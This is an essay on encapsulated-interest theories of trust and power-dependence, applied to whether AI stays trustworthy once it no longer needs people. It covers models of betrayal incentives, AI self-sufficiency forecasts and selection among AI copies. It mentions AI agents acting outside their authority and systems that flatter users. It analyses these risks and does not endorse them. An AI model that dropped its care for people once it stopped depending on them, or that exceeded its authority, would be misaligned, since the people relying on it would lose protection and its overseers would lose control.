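# Trust based on mutual need, and what becomes of it when an AI no longer needs people

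## What does it mean to trust someone because they have a stake in you?

The American political scientist Russell Hardin (1940–2017) set out the encapsulated interest account of trust most fully in his book *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002). Hardin held that people can trust someone who wants to continue a relationship with them and therefore takes their interests into account. Two nurses who have covered each other's shifts for years can trust each other in this sense, because each would lose something of value if the arrangement broke down.

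Philosophers, economists and sociologists disagree about what trust is and what makes people live up to it. Hardin's answer, one of several, is that trust rests on what the trusted party would lose if the relationship ended. The people he wrote about all needed other people for something. A sufficiently capable AI might be able to run its own power stations, make its own chips and do its own research without people. If Hardin is right, it is unclear what trust in such an AI could rest on.

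Hardin (2004), in *Internet Capital*, an essay on cooperation online, linked the need for trust to the size of societies. In a band of one or two hundred people, everyone watches everyone else, a thief is soon known to all, and communal norms are enough to keep most people reliable. Those norms are no longer enough once labour is divided and people depend on doctors and lawyers whose work they cannot judge. Governments and courts cover part of the gap, and trust covers another part. But Hardin concluded that encapsulated interest cannot regulate our dealings with everyone, since nobody can keep up close continuing relationships with vast numbers of people.

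### The definition

InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, includes the book's definition in its list of definitions of trust. According to Hardin, when I trust you, I believe that you benefit from giving weight to my interests in the matter at hand. You benefit because you value "the continuation of our relationship", and so "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests".

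When A trusts B because B has a stake in A, the stake is what B would lose if their relationship ended. B gets something from dealing with A and wants to keep getting it, but A would deal with B less, or not at all, if B treated A badly. B therefore has a reason of its own to treat A well, at least in the matters A cares about and can observe. Without a stake, B would not have this reason. A's trust also depends on A believing that B is in this position.

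Hardin's claim is only that B has a strong interest in doing what A trusts B to do. In *Internet Capital* he wrote that B may still let A down, and that A need not believe otherwise. B also has to be able to do the task. A devoted friend with no medical training has every motive to treat a patient well but is the wrong person to operate.

In *Trust in Society*, Karen Cook explained that B may take A's interests into account because B identifies closely with A and values A's welfare highly, as a mother does with her child. More commonly, she added, B wants to keep the relationship. The definition covers both motives but excludes pure altruism, where B helps only because helping is right. Cook suspected that many apparent cases of such altruism are closer to encapsulated interest. She may be right, but identification and the wish to keep a relationship are still different motives, and B can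 have one without the other. A mother may go on caring for a child who has nothing to give her, when a trading partner would have no such reason to continue.

### One person, one matter

Hardin thought that when people say simply that they trust someone, they are using shorthand for a three-part relation in which A trusts B to do X. Cook gives the example of a person going on holiday who trusts a neighbour with her money, her mail and perhaps her cat, but not with her car or her child.

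The third part matters because B's stake in A may be large enough to keep B honest about one thing but too small for another. Even within a good continuing relationship, Hardin asked, to whom would you sell your house in return for a large monthly sum over twenty years if no court would enforce the contract? A person might readily trust a longtime friend with the spare key to the same house.

B's trustworthiness also depends on who A is. On Hardin's account, one person can be right to trust B while another is right to distrust B, because B may have a valuable relationship with the first and none with the second. If trustworthiness were a character trait, like honesty, one of them would have to be mistaken. Hardin thought that allowing both to be right counted in his account's favour, since people often do have such different relationships with the same person.

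### Trust is a belief, and trustworthiness is what the belief is about

For Hardin, trusting someone means believing that they are trustworthy in the matter at hand. Entrusting them with something, such as money, is a separate act, which Cook describes as a decision to take a risk. People take such risks for many reasons. A driver whose car breaks down in a village with one garage will leave it there whatever she thinks of the mechanic. She may also trust a neighbour completely without ever having occasion to lend them anything.

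*The evolution of trust as a cognitive shortcut in repeated interactions* (2025), a game-theoretic paper, criticises earlier work in economics and computer science for effectively equating trust with high levels of cooperation. Fear, law and habit can also lead people to cooperate, so how often they cooperate does not show how much of that cooperation is due to trust.

Trustworthiness, by contrast, belongs to B. B is trustworthy if B has motives that lead B to do what A trusts B to do. Hardin complained that most theories of trust are really theories of trustworthiness, and Cook calls this confusion perhaps the most common flaw in the literature. The confusion also matters in practice. When newspapers lament a decline of trust, they seem to want people to believe in officials and companies more. If the real problem is that those officials or companies have little reason to treat people well,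 more belief would only make people easier to cheat.

Belief and motive are separate, so they can fail to match. A confidence trickster's victim trusts someone untrustworthy. The opposite error, distrusting someone trustworthy, does less harm in any one case but may do more over a lifetime. Hardin (1992), in *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust*, argued that people judge others with whatever knowledge they have, and that a continuing relationship is only one source of it. Early experience is another. Someone treated badly when young may expect little of anybody, refuse dealings that would have gone well, and so have fewer chances to learn that the expectation was wrong.

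### Why coinciding interests are not enough

We can often predict that someone will do what suits us even if they give us no thought. Immanuel Kant took his daily walk so punctually that his neighbours could have told the time by it, an example that Faulkner (2017) retells from Hardin's book in *The Problem of Trust*. The neighbours could rely on Kant, but he did not walk for their sake and they did not suppose that he did. Hardin concluded that they did not trust him to walk past. He had made a similar point about the sun, saying that he did not trust it to rise but merely had great confidence that it would (quoted by InterPARES Trust from a 2008 book by Marek Kohn).

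Clocks and suns have no interests, so a more instructive case is one in which both parties have interests that happen to align. Two drivers approaching each other on a North American road each keep to the right because the other does. Hardin describes this kind of convention as self-reinforcing, because everyone finds it in her own interest to comply. Each driver stakes her life on the other's conduct, but the other's safety is among her reasons for keeping right only insofar as a collision would hurt them both.

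B may count A's interests because they are A's, or only because they coincide with B's own. We can test which by supposing that A's interests change and everything else stays the same. If Kant's neighbours had come to need him to walk past at nine, he would still have set out at eight. A friend who walked past at eight because the neighbours wanted him to would have had a reason to change his time. In the same way, if B counts A's interests because they are A's, B's reasons change when those interests do. If their interests only coincide, A is safe until B's own advantage lies elsewhere, and then nothing in the relationship stops B from acting against A's interests.

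None of this requires B to be fond of A. B ordinarily attends to A's interests because B wants to keep the relationship going. Many philosophers, following Annette Baier, think real trustworthiness also requires goodwill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives an example that supports their view. A sexist employer wants to keep his female employees near him, mainly so that he can daydream about them, so he treats them well and takes on enough of their interests to stop them leaving. He seems to be trustworthy by Hardin's definition, but most people would say he isn't if the women want more than surface courtesy.

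Hardin can reply by appealing to the three-part relation. The women can trust this man to pay them on time and speak to them politely, but not with anything that depends on his respect for them. This reply preserves his definition, but it concedes that a stake secures only enough regard for A to keep A in the relationship. It does not protect A from harm that A cannot detect or will put up with.

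### The gun to the head

A cruder way for A to give B a reason to do what A wants is to point a gun at B. Hardin used this case to show where talking about trust is pointless. He wrote in *Internet Capital* that trust arises where there is a substantial risk that the other person will default, and at gunpoint there is almost no such risk.

Farrell (2004), in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, used the same example to answer the philosopher Lawrence Becker, who had objected that trust of Hardin's kind is indistinguishable from knowledge and power. The gunman has power over his victim and knows that the victim has an overwhelming interest in obeying. If Becker were right, the gunman would be trusting his victim, and he clearly is not. Farrell argues, as Hardin does, that the gunman is too certain for trust to be relevant.

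But certainty can hardly be the only difference. Hardin's definition requires A to be "quite sure" that B values the relationship, and a person may be nearly as sure of an old friend as a gunman is of his victim. The definition also supplies another difference, even if Hardin did not rest the case on it. The friend wants the relationship to continue, whereas the victim wants it to end, heeds the gunman's wishes only to get away, and would have no reason to obey without the gun.

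Online games are a milder case of the same kind, where A has nothing to trust B about because B isn't free to act badly. Hardin observed that strangers, sometimes millions of them, play in orderly ways without needing to trust one another, because the program limits the moves they can make.

### One-way and mutual trust

Economists study trust in the laboratory with the trust game. In a simple version that Faulkner describes, an investor has £100 and may send any part of it to a second player, the trustee. The experimenter multiplies whatever the investor sends by four. The trustee then decides how much to return, if anything. If the investor sends everything and the trustee splits the resulting £400 evenly, both finish with £200.

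Only the investor has to trust, because the investor can lose everything while the trustee can only gain. For this reason, *The evolution of trust as a cognitive shortcut in repeated interactions* describes the game as effectively a one-sided Prisoner's Dilemma. In the full Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In the trust game, only the trustee is tempted to betray. A trustee who cares only about money and will never meet the investor again keeps the £400. An investor who foresees this keeps the £100, and they both miss out on the gain they could have shared.

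When the exchange is repeated, a trustee who keeps the whole £400 today will receive no transfer tomorrow. The investor's interest in getting money back therefore becomes the trustee's interest too, which is the simplest form of encapsulation. So one-way trust can work, and much buying and selling depends on it. A customer who pays an online retailer in advance relies on the retailer, but the retailer, as Hardin noted, has no need to trust the customer.

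In mutual trust, each party trusts the other in some matters and is trusted in others, as with the nurses or friends who lend each other money. Hardin thought such relationships more stable than one-way trust when they continue over time. Each party's good conduct makes the relationship worth keeping for the other, which gives the other a continuing reason to be trustworthy. Each can also respond to a lapse by withholding favours, instead of having to either tolerate it or leave. Hardin stressed that people who have dealt with each other repeatedly, with both at risk, can also learn whether the other wants the relationship to last. One-way trust depends entirely on how much the trusted party thinks the relationship is worth to it.

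Mutual need not mean equal. Both nurses may have a stake while one of them could replace the other within a week.

### The arithmetic of a repeated relationship

The theory of repeated games makes it possible to say how large a stake has to be. Suppose A and B deal with each other in rounds, with no fixed last round. In each round A trusts B with something, and B either honours the trust or betrays it. If B betrays A, A never trusts B again. Four numbers describe B's position:

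- r is what B earns in a round by honouring A's trust.
- t is what B earns, once, by betraying it.
- w is what B earns in each round afterwards, without A. This is B's outside option.
- d, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight B gives to the next round compared with the present one. It is lower if B is impatient or if the relationship may end for other reasons.

If B always honours A's trust, B earns r now, then r weighted by d, then r weighted by d twice over, and so on. The series adds up to r/(1 − d). If B betrays A now, B takes t at once and w in every later round, which adds up to t + dw/(1 − d). B does at least as well by honouring the trust when the first total is no smaller than the second. Rearranged, the condition is:

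d(r − w)/(1 − d) ≥ t − r

The left side is B's stake, the value today of everything B would lose from the next round on. The right side is the temptation, the extra amount B gets today by cheating.

If r = 10, t = 30, w = 2 and d = 0.9, the stake is 0.9 × 8 / 0.1, or 72, and the temptation is 30 − 10, or 20. B would give up 72 to gain 20, so A's trust is safe by a wide margin. Comparing B's totals leads to the same conclusion, since honouring the trust is worth 100 to B and betraying it is worth 48.

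The margin depends heavily on d. With the other numbers unchanged, B honours A's trust only if d is at least 20/28, or about 0.71. If d drops to 0.5, perhaps because A is elderly or B is about to move away, the stake shrinks to 8 and B cheats. A larger gain from betrayal can also lead B to cheat. At d = 0.9 the stake is 72, so B cheats only if betrayal is worth more than 82. Hardin's unenforceable house sale has this problem, because the buyer may value the friendship a good deal but the house is worth more. A better outside option (a higher w) also reduces B's stake.

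A known last round is even worse for cooperation. In that round B has no future with A to protect, so B cheats. Both can foresee this, so B gains nothing by behaving well in the round before and cheats then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. Faulkner uses this argument to show that cooperation breaks down whenever the parties know in advance when the relationship will end, so it depends on their being uncertain about that.

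The formula describes B's trustworthiness. A's trust is the belief that the condition holds, and A rarely knows the four numbers. The calculation also assumes that A will notice a betrayal, which A must do to respond to it.

This closely fits a real case that Cook reports from the anthropologist Jean Ensminger. The Orma of north-eastern Kenya keep cattle in remote camps, where an owner cannot watch the herder. Owners used to send their sons. Now that the sons are at school, owners hire outsiders, pay them more than the market wage and treat some of them almost as adopted sons. The extra pay widens the gap between r and w because a herder who loses the job cannot expect to find another as good. Ensminger argued that the wage was the main mechanism, and that close supervision gave way over time to loyalty and looser accounting. The kinship might have mattered more than she allowed, since the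 owners offered it together with the higher wage.

Laboratory results fit less well. Faulkner reports that people playing the trust game once, with a stranger they know nothing about, mostly cooperate anyway and think the trustee ought to. The formula predicts that a purely self-interested trustee would return nothing. Hardin could accept this, because he never claimed encapsulated interest was the only ground for relying on people. He counted moral commitment and settled character as credible alternatives but thought them much less common. The experiments suggest he may have underrated them, at least for modest sums among people raised to keep their word.

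### What "interest" means for an AI

Applying any of this to an AI requires saying what its interests are, which we can do without deciding whether it has experiences. An AI has an interest in an outcome if it reliably acts to bring that outcome about in varied circumstances, and finds another route when the first is blocked. In this sense, a chess program has an interest in winning, whether or not it minds losing. The numbers r, t and w then stand for how strongly the AI's conduct favours one outcome over another. The evidence has to be conduct, so a system that produces statements about valuing its users but acts against them whenever doing so serves another goal has shown no interest in keeping them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most philosophers would accept talk of trust in AI only if such trust shares important features with trust between persons. Hardin's account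 is among the easier ones to apply to AI because it depends on what the trusted party has reason to do, and goals are enough to supply a reason.

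## What happens to this trust when one side needs the other much less?

Suppose that B, the trusted party in the worked example, can now earn w = 9 a round without A, up from 2. B still earns r = 10 a round by honouring A's trust and t = 30 by betraying it once, and still weights the next round at d = 0.9. B's stake, d/(1 − d) × (r − w), falls from 72 to 9, while the temptation, t − r, stays at 20, so B cheats. Betraying A's trust is now worth 30 + 81 = 111 to B, compared with 100 for honouring it.

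The turning point comes where 9 × (10 − w) = 20, or w ≈ 7.8. B can cross it just because its alternatives improve, even if it is as patient as before, earns as much from A and would gain no more by cheating. A can't predict this from B's good record, because B built that record when its alternatives were poor.

A can still trust B in smaller matters. At w = 9, B would resist a betrayal worth up to 19, far below the earlier limit of 82. At w = 10, B has nothing at stake and keeps faith only where cheating would gain it nothing extra. When w is above 10, B does better by leaving.

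A may also be able to pay B to stay honest, but only while A has enough to offer. When B's outside option, w, is 9, B honours A's trust if B earns at least 11.1 a round, which is 0.1 × 30 plus 0.9 × 9. For each further point on B's outside option, A must pay B another 0.9 a round. The Orma cattle owners did something similar when they paid hired herders more than the market wage.

A rise in w can also undermine trust before it happens. Suppose both parties know that B's outside option will jump to 9 in the eleventh round, and that A cannot pay more. A will stop trusting B from that round on, and B will get 9 a round whether or not it cheats in the tenth. B will therefore cheat in the tenth. A expects this and won't trust B in the tenth round, so B has no reason to be honest in the ninth, and so on back to the first, just as when the last round is known. B may sincerely promise today to keep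 to the present terms, but A has no reason to believe that B will still want to after the jump. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. If neither side knows when the jump will come, cooperation may last for a while.

### Power as the other side's dependence

The American sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) gave the standard account of unequal need in *Power-Dependence Relations*. He argued that power belongs to a relationship, so anyone who calls a person powerful should say over whom. The same person may dominate one acquaintance and defer to another. A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, which rises with how much B wants what A supplies and falls with how easily B could get it elsewhere. For example, an employee with other good job offers depends less on her present employer. In the worked example, the gap between r and w is a rough measure of B's dependence on A.

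A's power over B and A's grounds for trusting B therefore have a common source. Becker's complaint that Hardin's kind of trust is indistinguishable from power looks stronger here than it did in the case of the gunman. Farrell allowed that power may sometimes produce trust, but insisted that the two remain distinct. He was right, since A can have power over B without knowing it, and so without trusting B. But if A loses that power, A also loses the grounds for trusting B.

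Emerson illustrated a shift in power with the example of two children who have only each other to play with and who take turns. Then a third child moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with only one of them. The child with two friends now needs the original playmate less. Emerson predicted that this child will slowly come to dominate the original pair's games, even if none of the three understands why.

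Emerson described four changes that could restore the balance. The weaker child might lose interest in playing together, or find new friends. The stronger child might come to care more about the friendship, perhaps because the weaker one offers admiration. Or the two other children might join forces, so that the stronger one has to deal with them together or play alone. Emerson thought trade unions worked in this last way.

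All four even out the power, but not all of them help with trust. If the weaker child loses interest or finds new friends, it has less to lose, but the stronger child has no more reason to treat it well. At w = 9, B gains only 1 a round by dealing with A. If A also comes to gain only 1, their power is balanced, but w is still 9 for B, and B still cheats. Emerson recognised that a relationship can be balanced at any level of dependence, and contrasted two casual friends with Leopold and Loeb, the inseparable Chicago students who committed a murder together in 1924. Hardin's kind of trust requires the trusted party to depend a good deal on the truster, but the two need not depend on each other equally.

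Admiration and joint action increase the stronger party's dependence. Emerson noted that prestige is easy to give and that many people value it highly. An AI might not value it at all.

Weaker people sometimes change their own values instead, so that giving in hurts less. Emerson called this cost reduction, and thought it might explain why people identify with someone who mistreats them. This makes them feel better but leaves them just as exposed to the next demand.

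### Promises from someone nobody can punish

Reimann and Schilke (2015) explain in *How Power Affects Our Faith in Others* that powerful people tend to have many partners to choose from, so they value any one relationship less and can betray it without losing much. On Hardin's account, a weaker party who recognizes this should trust them less.

In *Absolute power can be a terrible weakness*, Farrell considers a ruler whom nobody can punish. "Absolute power implies absolute impunity", Farrell writes, so the ruler has no incentive to keep a promise once breaking it is more advantageous. People who understand this will not believe the ruler's promises. Threats also become less effective, because people who give in may only invite more abuse.

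Farrell's examples come from Donald Trump's dealings with American institutions. Law firms that submitted to his administration found they owed far more than they had expected. Columbia University made humiliating concessions and then faced demands for much greater ones. Farrell thought Trump would have been stronger if he had kept his deals, because more of his opponents would have had a reason to side with him.

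But this is a weakness only in someone who needs other people to come over to their side. In a paper on power that Farrell draws on, Hardin took up the philosopher David Hume's point that a tyrant's own physical strength does not reach far. The rest of his power depends on what people think, including what they think others will do. Hardin quoted a lawyer who said that no state could make everyone obey at gunpoint, because it would have too few soldiers and police, and they would eventually have to sleep.

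A dictator may be able to replace any particular soldier, but he needs an army, so he has some reason to treat it well and to accept limits that make his promises believable. An AI that could run and defend its own machines would not have this reason, because it could pursue its goals just as well if people believed none of its promises.

Distrust can be useful to the weaker side while it still has some power. Cook, Hardin and Levi (2005) argue in *Cooperation Without Trust?* that societies can work well without much trust, because people also cooperate to protect their reputations, or because courts enforce contracts and employers monitor their staff. They think distrust can produce better cooperation than trust does, since it prompts people to build safeguards. For example, the founders of the United States set up checks and balances because they distrusted government. Such safeguards require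 someone who can hold the stronger party to them.

### Hume's weaker creatures

Hume considered a more extreme inequality in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined a species of rational creatures living among us, so much weaker in body and mind that they could not resist us or ever make us feel their resentment. Hume held that humanity would oblige us to treat these creatures with "gentle usage", but that strictly speaking we would owe them no justice (quoted in Zagorac, *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*).

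Hume used "justice" mainly to mean the rules about property and promises. He thought people keep these rules because everyone benefits from a society that keeps them. We would gain nothing by extending such rules to creatures that could not hurt us or refuse us anything. They would own things only as long as we allowed it.

Being needed protects A only if A can also withhold what B needs. In the worked example, A stops dealing with B when B cheats, and B loses what A supplied. Hume's creatures might be useful workers on whom we relied heavily, but they could not withhold their labour, however badly we treated them. We would need to treat them only well enough to keep them fit for work. Emerson built the ability to withhold into his theory, describing each party as able, to some degree, to grant or deny what the other wants.

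Hume said that such inequality plainly existed between people and animals. He also observed that Europeans had been tempted to see themselves as being as superior to American Indians as to animals, and had thrown off the restraints of justice and "even of humanity" towards them. If he was right, weaker creatures could not count on the gentleness that he thought we would owe them.

Annette Baier examined the passage in *Hume on Resentment*. She stressed that the creatures, being rational, can obey orders, give up possessions and resent their inferior status. They have something like social relations with their masters, but they have no part in the conventions that create rights and duties, and do not benefit from them. On her reading, Hume excludes these creatures from justice even though they can resent being excluded.

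Zagorac calls the passage controversial. An obvious objection is that infants and some severely disabled adults cannot resist us either, yet most people think that robbing them would be unjust as well as unkind. A defender of Hume could reply that these people have relatives and friends who would make us feel their resentment. But that reply applies only to those who have allies among the strong, so it would not cover a species that had none.

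A defender could also say that Hume was explaining how rules of justice arise, which is a separate question from who deserves their protection. This reading is more useful for thinking about trust, because even if the creatures deserved justice, that alone would not be a good reason for them to trust us to provide it.

### Do people trust the powerful less?

In a series of experiments, Schilke, Reimann and Cook's *Power Decreases Trust in Social Exchange* (2015) found that people in a weak position trusted their partners more than people in a strong position did. If people reasoned as Hardin's account suggests they should, those in a weak position would instead be wary of a stronger partner. Karen Cook had written *Cooperation Without Trust?* with Hardin, so she was unlikely to be looking for a way to dismiss his views.

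Reimann and Schilke describe four studies. In the first, participants negotiated over a consignment of mobile phones. Each participant could fall back on another buyer if the talks failed, and the researchers varied how good that fallback was. Participants with a good fallback scored significantly lower on a survey of how much they trusted the other negotiator.

In the second study, participants played a trust game in which the researchers tripled any money a participant sent. Participants who could switch partners sent significantly less. On Hardin's account, one might have expected them to send more, because a partner who could be dropped had more reason to behave well.

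The third and fourth studies asked participants to imagine they were typists with a potential new client. They could give the client a free sample, hoping for paid jobs later, or save their time. The researchers told participants how urgently they needed the business and how much the client depended on their services. In both studies, participants in the stronger position were significantly less trusting.

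The fourth study also looked at why the weaker participants trusted more. Eller College of Management's *More Power Means Less Trust* (2015) explains that the researchers asked about the client's ability, integrity and benevolence. The greater trust was linked to believing the client was benevolent, and the researchers found no significant effect for ability or integrity. Their statistical analysis suggested that having little power made people more hopeful, that hope made the client seem kinder, and that this led them to trust.

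The researchers explain this by motivated cognition, the tendency to reach conclusions that one wants to be true. Depending on someone who may be both powerful and predatory is frightening, so people persuade themselves that the person means well. A stronger party has less to fear and so less need to persuade itself. This resembles Emerson's cost reduction, except that the weaker party changes its beliefs about the stronger one rather than its own values.

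Some of the results have another possible explanation. Someone who badly needs work may give a client a free sample without thinking well of him, because she has few other chances. MacKenzie and Moore (2024), in *As-if trust*, argue that people can have reasons to act as if they trust even when they have good reason to distrust, and that acting this way is different from trusting. Hardin would have agreed, since he separated the belief from the act of taking a risk. This explanation weakens the evidence from the money players sent and the samples typists gave, but it does not account for the survey answers in the first study or the belief in the client's benevolence in the fourth.

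Comparing weak and strong participants also cannot show whether weakness made people more trusting, strength made them less trusting, or both. In some other experiments, which included pairs of equals, people on both sides of an unequal relationship trusted less than equals did. So dependence may not always make people more trusting.

Two papers provide some further support for the original finding. Schilke, Reimann and Cook (2016), in *Power, whether situational or durable, decreases both relational and generalized trust*, extended the claim to lasting positions of power and to trust in people generally. *Lower social status predicts greater behavioral trust in social exchanges* attributes a similar pattern to people of lower status feeling less powerful. It combines correlational evidence with experiments, with participants from a range of social classes.

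Opinion polls show a different pattern. Reimann and Schilke themselves cite a 2014 poll in which only 24 per cent of Americans said they trusted the federal government. They suggest that people find it easier to distrust distant officials than powerful people they deal with personally. That seems plausible, though their experiments did not test it. An assistant that someone talks to every day might seem more like a familiar person than a distant institution, even if the company behind it is distant.

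The weaker side's trust is poor evidence that the stronger side deserves it. Eller College of Management gives the example of a single mother between homes whose prospective landlord owns properties across the city. He asks for a deposit before he has drawn up a lease. She has reason to be careful, because he can easily find another tenant. But she decides that he is kind, perhaps because she badly needs the flat. If people came to depend on AI for their income or medical care, they might likewise come to think well of it because distrusting it was too uncomfortable.

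Schilke and colleagues suggested that such "irrational" acts of trust help keep unequal societies stable, with better coordination and less conflict (quoted in Stanford News, 2015). But a stable hierarchy may suit the people at the top much better than those at the bottom. If the people at the bottom go on trusting whatever happens, those at the top have no need to earn that trust.

### What experiments between people leave open

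We can learn much more from these experiments about how people decide whether to trust than about whether their powerful partners deserved it. According to Eller College of Management, participants in some of the tasks were only supposedly interacting with another person, and the typist's client was imaginary. An experiment on how an AI behaves when it no longer needs someone would have to observe the AI.

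Participants also believed they were dealing with people. Most people have met enough strangers to have some idea how often one turns out to be kind, even if they are too hopeful in a particular case. Nobody has comparable experience of AI systems that can do without people. In *The Sociology of Trust*, a later survey of the field, Schilke, Reimann and Cook say that researchers still need to find out whether existing theories of trust apply to dealings with "non-human entities".

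The inequalities in the laboratory were also mild. Some players could switch partners and some negotiators had another buyer, but they all still needed someone to deal with. Unlike Hume's creatures, who could refuse nothing, participants in the trust game were allowed by the rules to keep their money, and the stronger player could not seize it.

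## Does needing people make today's AI systems trustworthy?

Today's AI systems need people at least as much as those participants needed one another. People build, power and repair the computers that AI runs on, and decide which systems run. In Hardin's terms this looks like an enormous stake, but it gives us grounds for trust only if the need will last and if an AI that treats people badly stands to lose some of what they supply.

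### What AI still gets from people

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed a test of this need in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human dropped dead, using whatever chips, power stations and robots it had. She wrote that today's systems clearly could not. They would have to maintain the power grid and the buildings that house their chips, and replace both as they wore out. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres.

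People also direct research, but their share of the work is shrinking fast. Cotra wrote that AI companies were already automating as much of their own research and development as they could. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) states that in September 2026 OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 AI agents at once on a famous unsolved problem about the equations of fluid flow. The figure comes from OpenAI itself, and the number of agents does not show how much of the work people had to direct or correct.

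Lo and Zhao's own paper is a smaller example. They disclose that ChatGPT and Claude checked and extended their mathematics, derived several results, searched the literature and prepared drafts. They say the idea and the framework were theirs alone. This is also a self-report, but it suggests that directing research can now amount to choosing the question and taking responsibility for the answer.

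AI systems also need people's permission to run, which is a different kind of need. People decide which systems to deploy, fund and copy, and a company can withdraw a model even if it needs little help with its work. But refusing permission only works if people can enforce the refusal, for instance by cutting off the electricity. If AI systems stop depending on people for physical needs such as power, they may no longer need permission either.

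The physical supply chain is changing more slowly, and in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, disagree about how much more slowly. Cotra estimated that manufacturers were making about 10,000 humanoid robots a year, though she agreed that the robots were not very useful. She mostly blames their software, while Lee thinks their bodies are also a serious obstacle. He argues that they lack the touch and dexterity of a human hand, and that nobody will pay for a robot that has to go back to the factory every week for repairs.

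Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart chip production, because so much of what the workers know has never been written down. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable. AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can readily supply.

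Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within twenty years, with a median estimate of fifty. Neither has much data to go on. Lee points to the slow spread of delivery robots and driverless taxis, and Cotra to the profits at stake and the range of things AI has already learned to do. Lee's examples seem the better guide to the physical work, but they come from a period when AI did little of the engineering.

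Cotra and Lee both expect an earlier stage in which an AI could run things by directing human workers through cameras and earpieces. Cotra suggests that a few thousand workers might be enough, while Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions. Lee hopes the workers would refuse. If they could not refuse, they would be like Hume's creatures, useful but without leverage.

### Butler's kindly machines

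In "Darwin Among the Machines", an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*, the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would become the superior race and that people would be to them what horses and dogs are to us. He thought that we treat our animals well on the whole, and that "it is reasonable to suppose that the machines will treat us kindly", since they would need us to feed them, repair them and build their offspring.

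Butler expected machines to stop depending entirely on us once they could reproduce on their own. He thought that day was remote, but he also noticed that people had every interest in bringing it closer and that machines were already helping to make machines. He ended the letter by calling for "war to the death" against them. It is hard to say how seriously he meant this, because two years later he argued in another letter to the same newspaper that machines are extra limbs of the human body and that treating them as rivals is a mistake.

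The comparison with animals is weaker than it looks, because someone who needs a kind of creature has a reason to keep up the supply but can still treat individual members badly. People who depended on sheep also ate them. Butler replied that machines could not eat us, but even a farmer who never ate mutton would need only a flock, and could replace any one sheep.

Hardin's kind of trust requires the trusted party to have a stake in the particular person who trusts it. An AI may depend on people for all its electricity and still lose none of it by misleading one user. In 2026, AI agents acted outside their authority even though they depended wholly on people for their hardware and electricity.

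### How helping people could spread

Lo and Zhao of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology take up Butler's suggestion in a draft theoretical model dated November 2026. They ask which kinds of conduct become more common when AI systems compete for the resources to copy themselves, leaving aside the systems' motives.

Copies of one AI system share the same weights, the numbers that determine how a trained system behaves, and often the same data centres. A single fault can therefore bring down a whole family of copies, and someone then has to restore them. In ordinary times, helping people leaves a copy with fewer resources for making new copies. But if people mainly restore the copies that have been useful to them, helping also makes a copy more likely to be restored after a failure.

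One of Lo and Zhao's examples shows why a family might do best by helping some of the time. Each cycle of training and deployment has a 5 per cent chance of a failure. In a normal cycle, a copy that serves only itself leaves two copies, and a copy that helps people leaves 1.8. After a failure, people restore every helpful copy and no others.

A family that never helps doubles every cycle until the first failure wipes it out. A family that always helps grows by a factor of 1.8 in normal cycles and loses nothing in a failure. A family in which half the copies help grows by a factor of 1.9 in normal cycles and loses half its copies in each failure. Over a hundred cycles with five failures, the third family ends up more than five times as large as the second. Nobody has to plan this, because families that happen to have the right proportion of helpers outgrow the rest.

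When people offer restoration and nothing else, the share of copies that help in the fastest-growing family is:

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a)/(2s − 1)

Here p is the chance of a failure in each cycle, and c is the fraction of its resources that a copy gives up by helping. People restore a helpful copy with probability s and mistakenly restore an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s, so s is the accuracy of their choices. The variable a is the family's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of what people can do for it. No copies help if the result is below 0, and all of them help if it is above 1. In the example, p/c is 0.05/0.10, or one half, and the rest of the formula is zero.

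People can do better by also rewarding helpful copies in ordinary times, for example with money or hardware. The whole family helps if the extra reward that helpful copies can expect makes up for the output they lose by helping. When helping takes 10 per cent of a copy's normal output and people judge correctly nine times in ten, the reward has to be worth at least 12.5 per cent of that output.

General prosperity does not have this effect. If helpful AI makes people richer and they respond by building data centres for every AI system, the unhelpful families gain as much as the helpful ones without the effort of helping. The main correction to Butler is that need favours good conduct only if the help people give each family depends on how that family has behaved.

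### How the two conditions wear away

So people have to direct their help accurately, and AI has to keep needing it. In the example, half the copies help if people judge perfectly, 38 per cent if people are right nine times in ten, and 18 per cent if they are right eight times in ten. Below about 74 per cent accuracy, no copies help. Even if people judge perfectly, no copies help once the family's own capacity to restore itself reaches about 53 per cent of what people provide.

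On this theory, more reliable AI would have less reason to be good to us, because rarer failures make both limits stricter. If failures happen in only 2 per cent of cycles, people have to judge correctly more than 86 per cent of the time, and a family stops helping once its own capacity to restore itself reaches about a fifth of people's.

AI can come to need people less in two ways. First, a family may put resources into its own means of recovery. Lo and Zhao find that once this protects the family more than helping people does, selection favours dropping the help altogether. Second, AI can need people less without gaining any new ability. If the number of people who can carry out repairs stays the same while the number of copies grows, each copy is likely to get less help from them, and whatever small capacity it has of its own matters more. If AI can also keep growing without human repairs,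 helping eventually stops for good.

Accurate judgement erodes because someone has to do the work of finding out how each system has behaved, while people who never check enjoy many of the same benefits. Lo and Zhao treat the habit of checking as an inherited trait and show that it dies out if people who don't check benefit equally. The habit can survive if people who check get enough extra benefit, but only once enough of them have it.

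The inheritance is hard to believe, since a government can hire inspectors in far less than a generation. But the free-riding problem does not depend on the inheritance. A company that pays for careful checks of its AI may lose business to a competitor that skips them.

A more serious gap, which Lo and Zhao partly acknowledge, is that companies stand between AI and the public. The engineers who restore a failed system mostly work for the firm that sells it. They have good reason to restore whatever earns money, which may include a system that flatters its users or keeps them online too long.

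### Some help may still be too little

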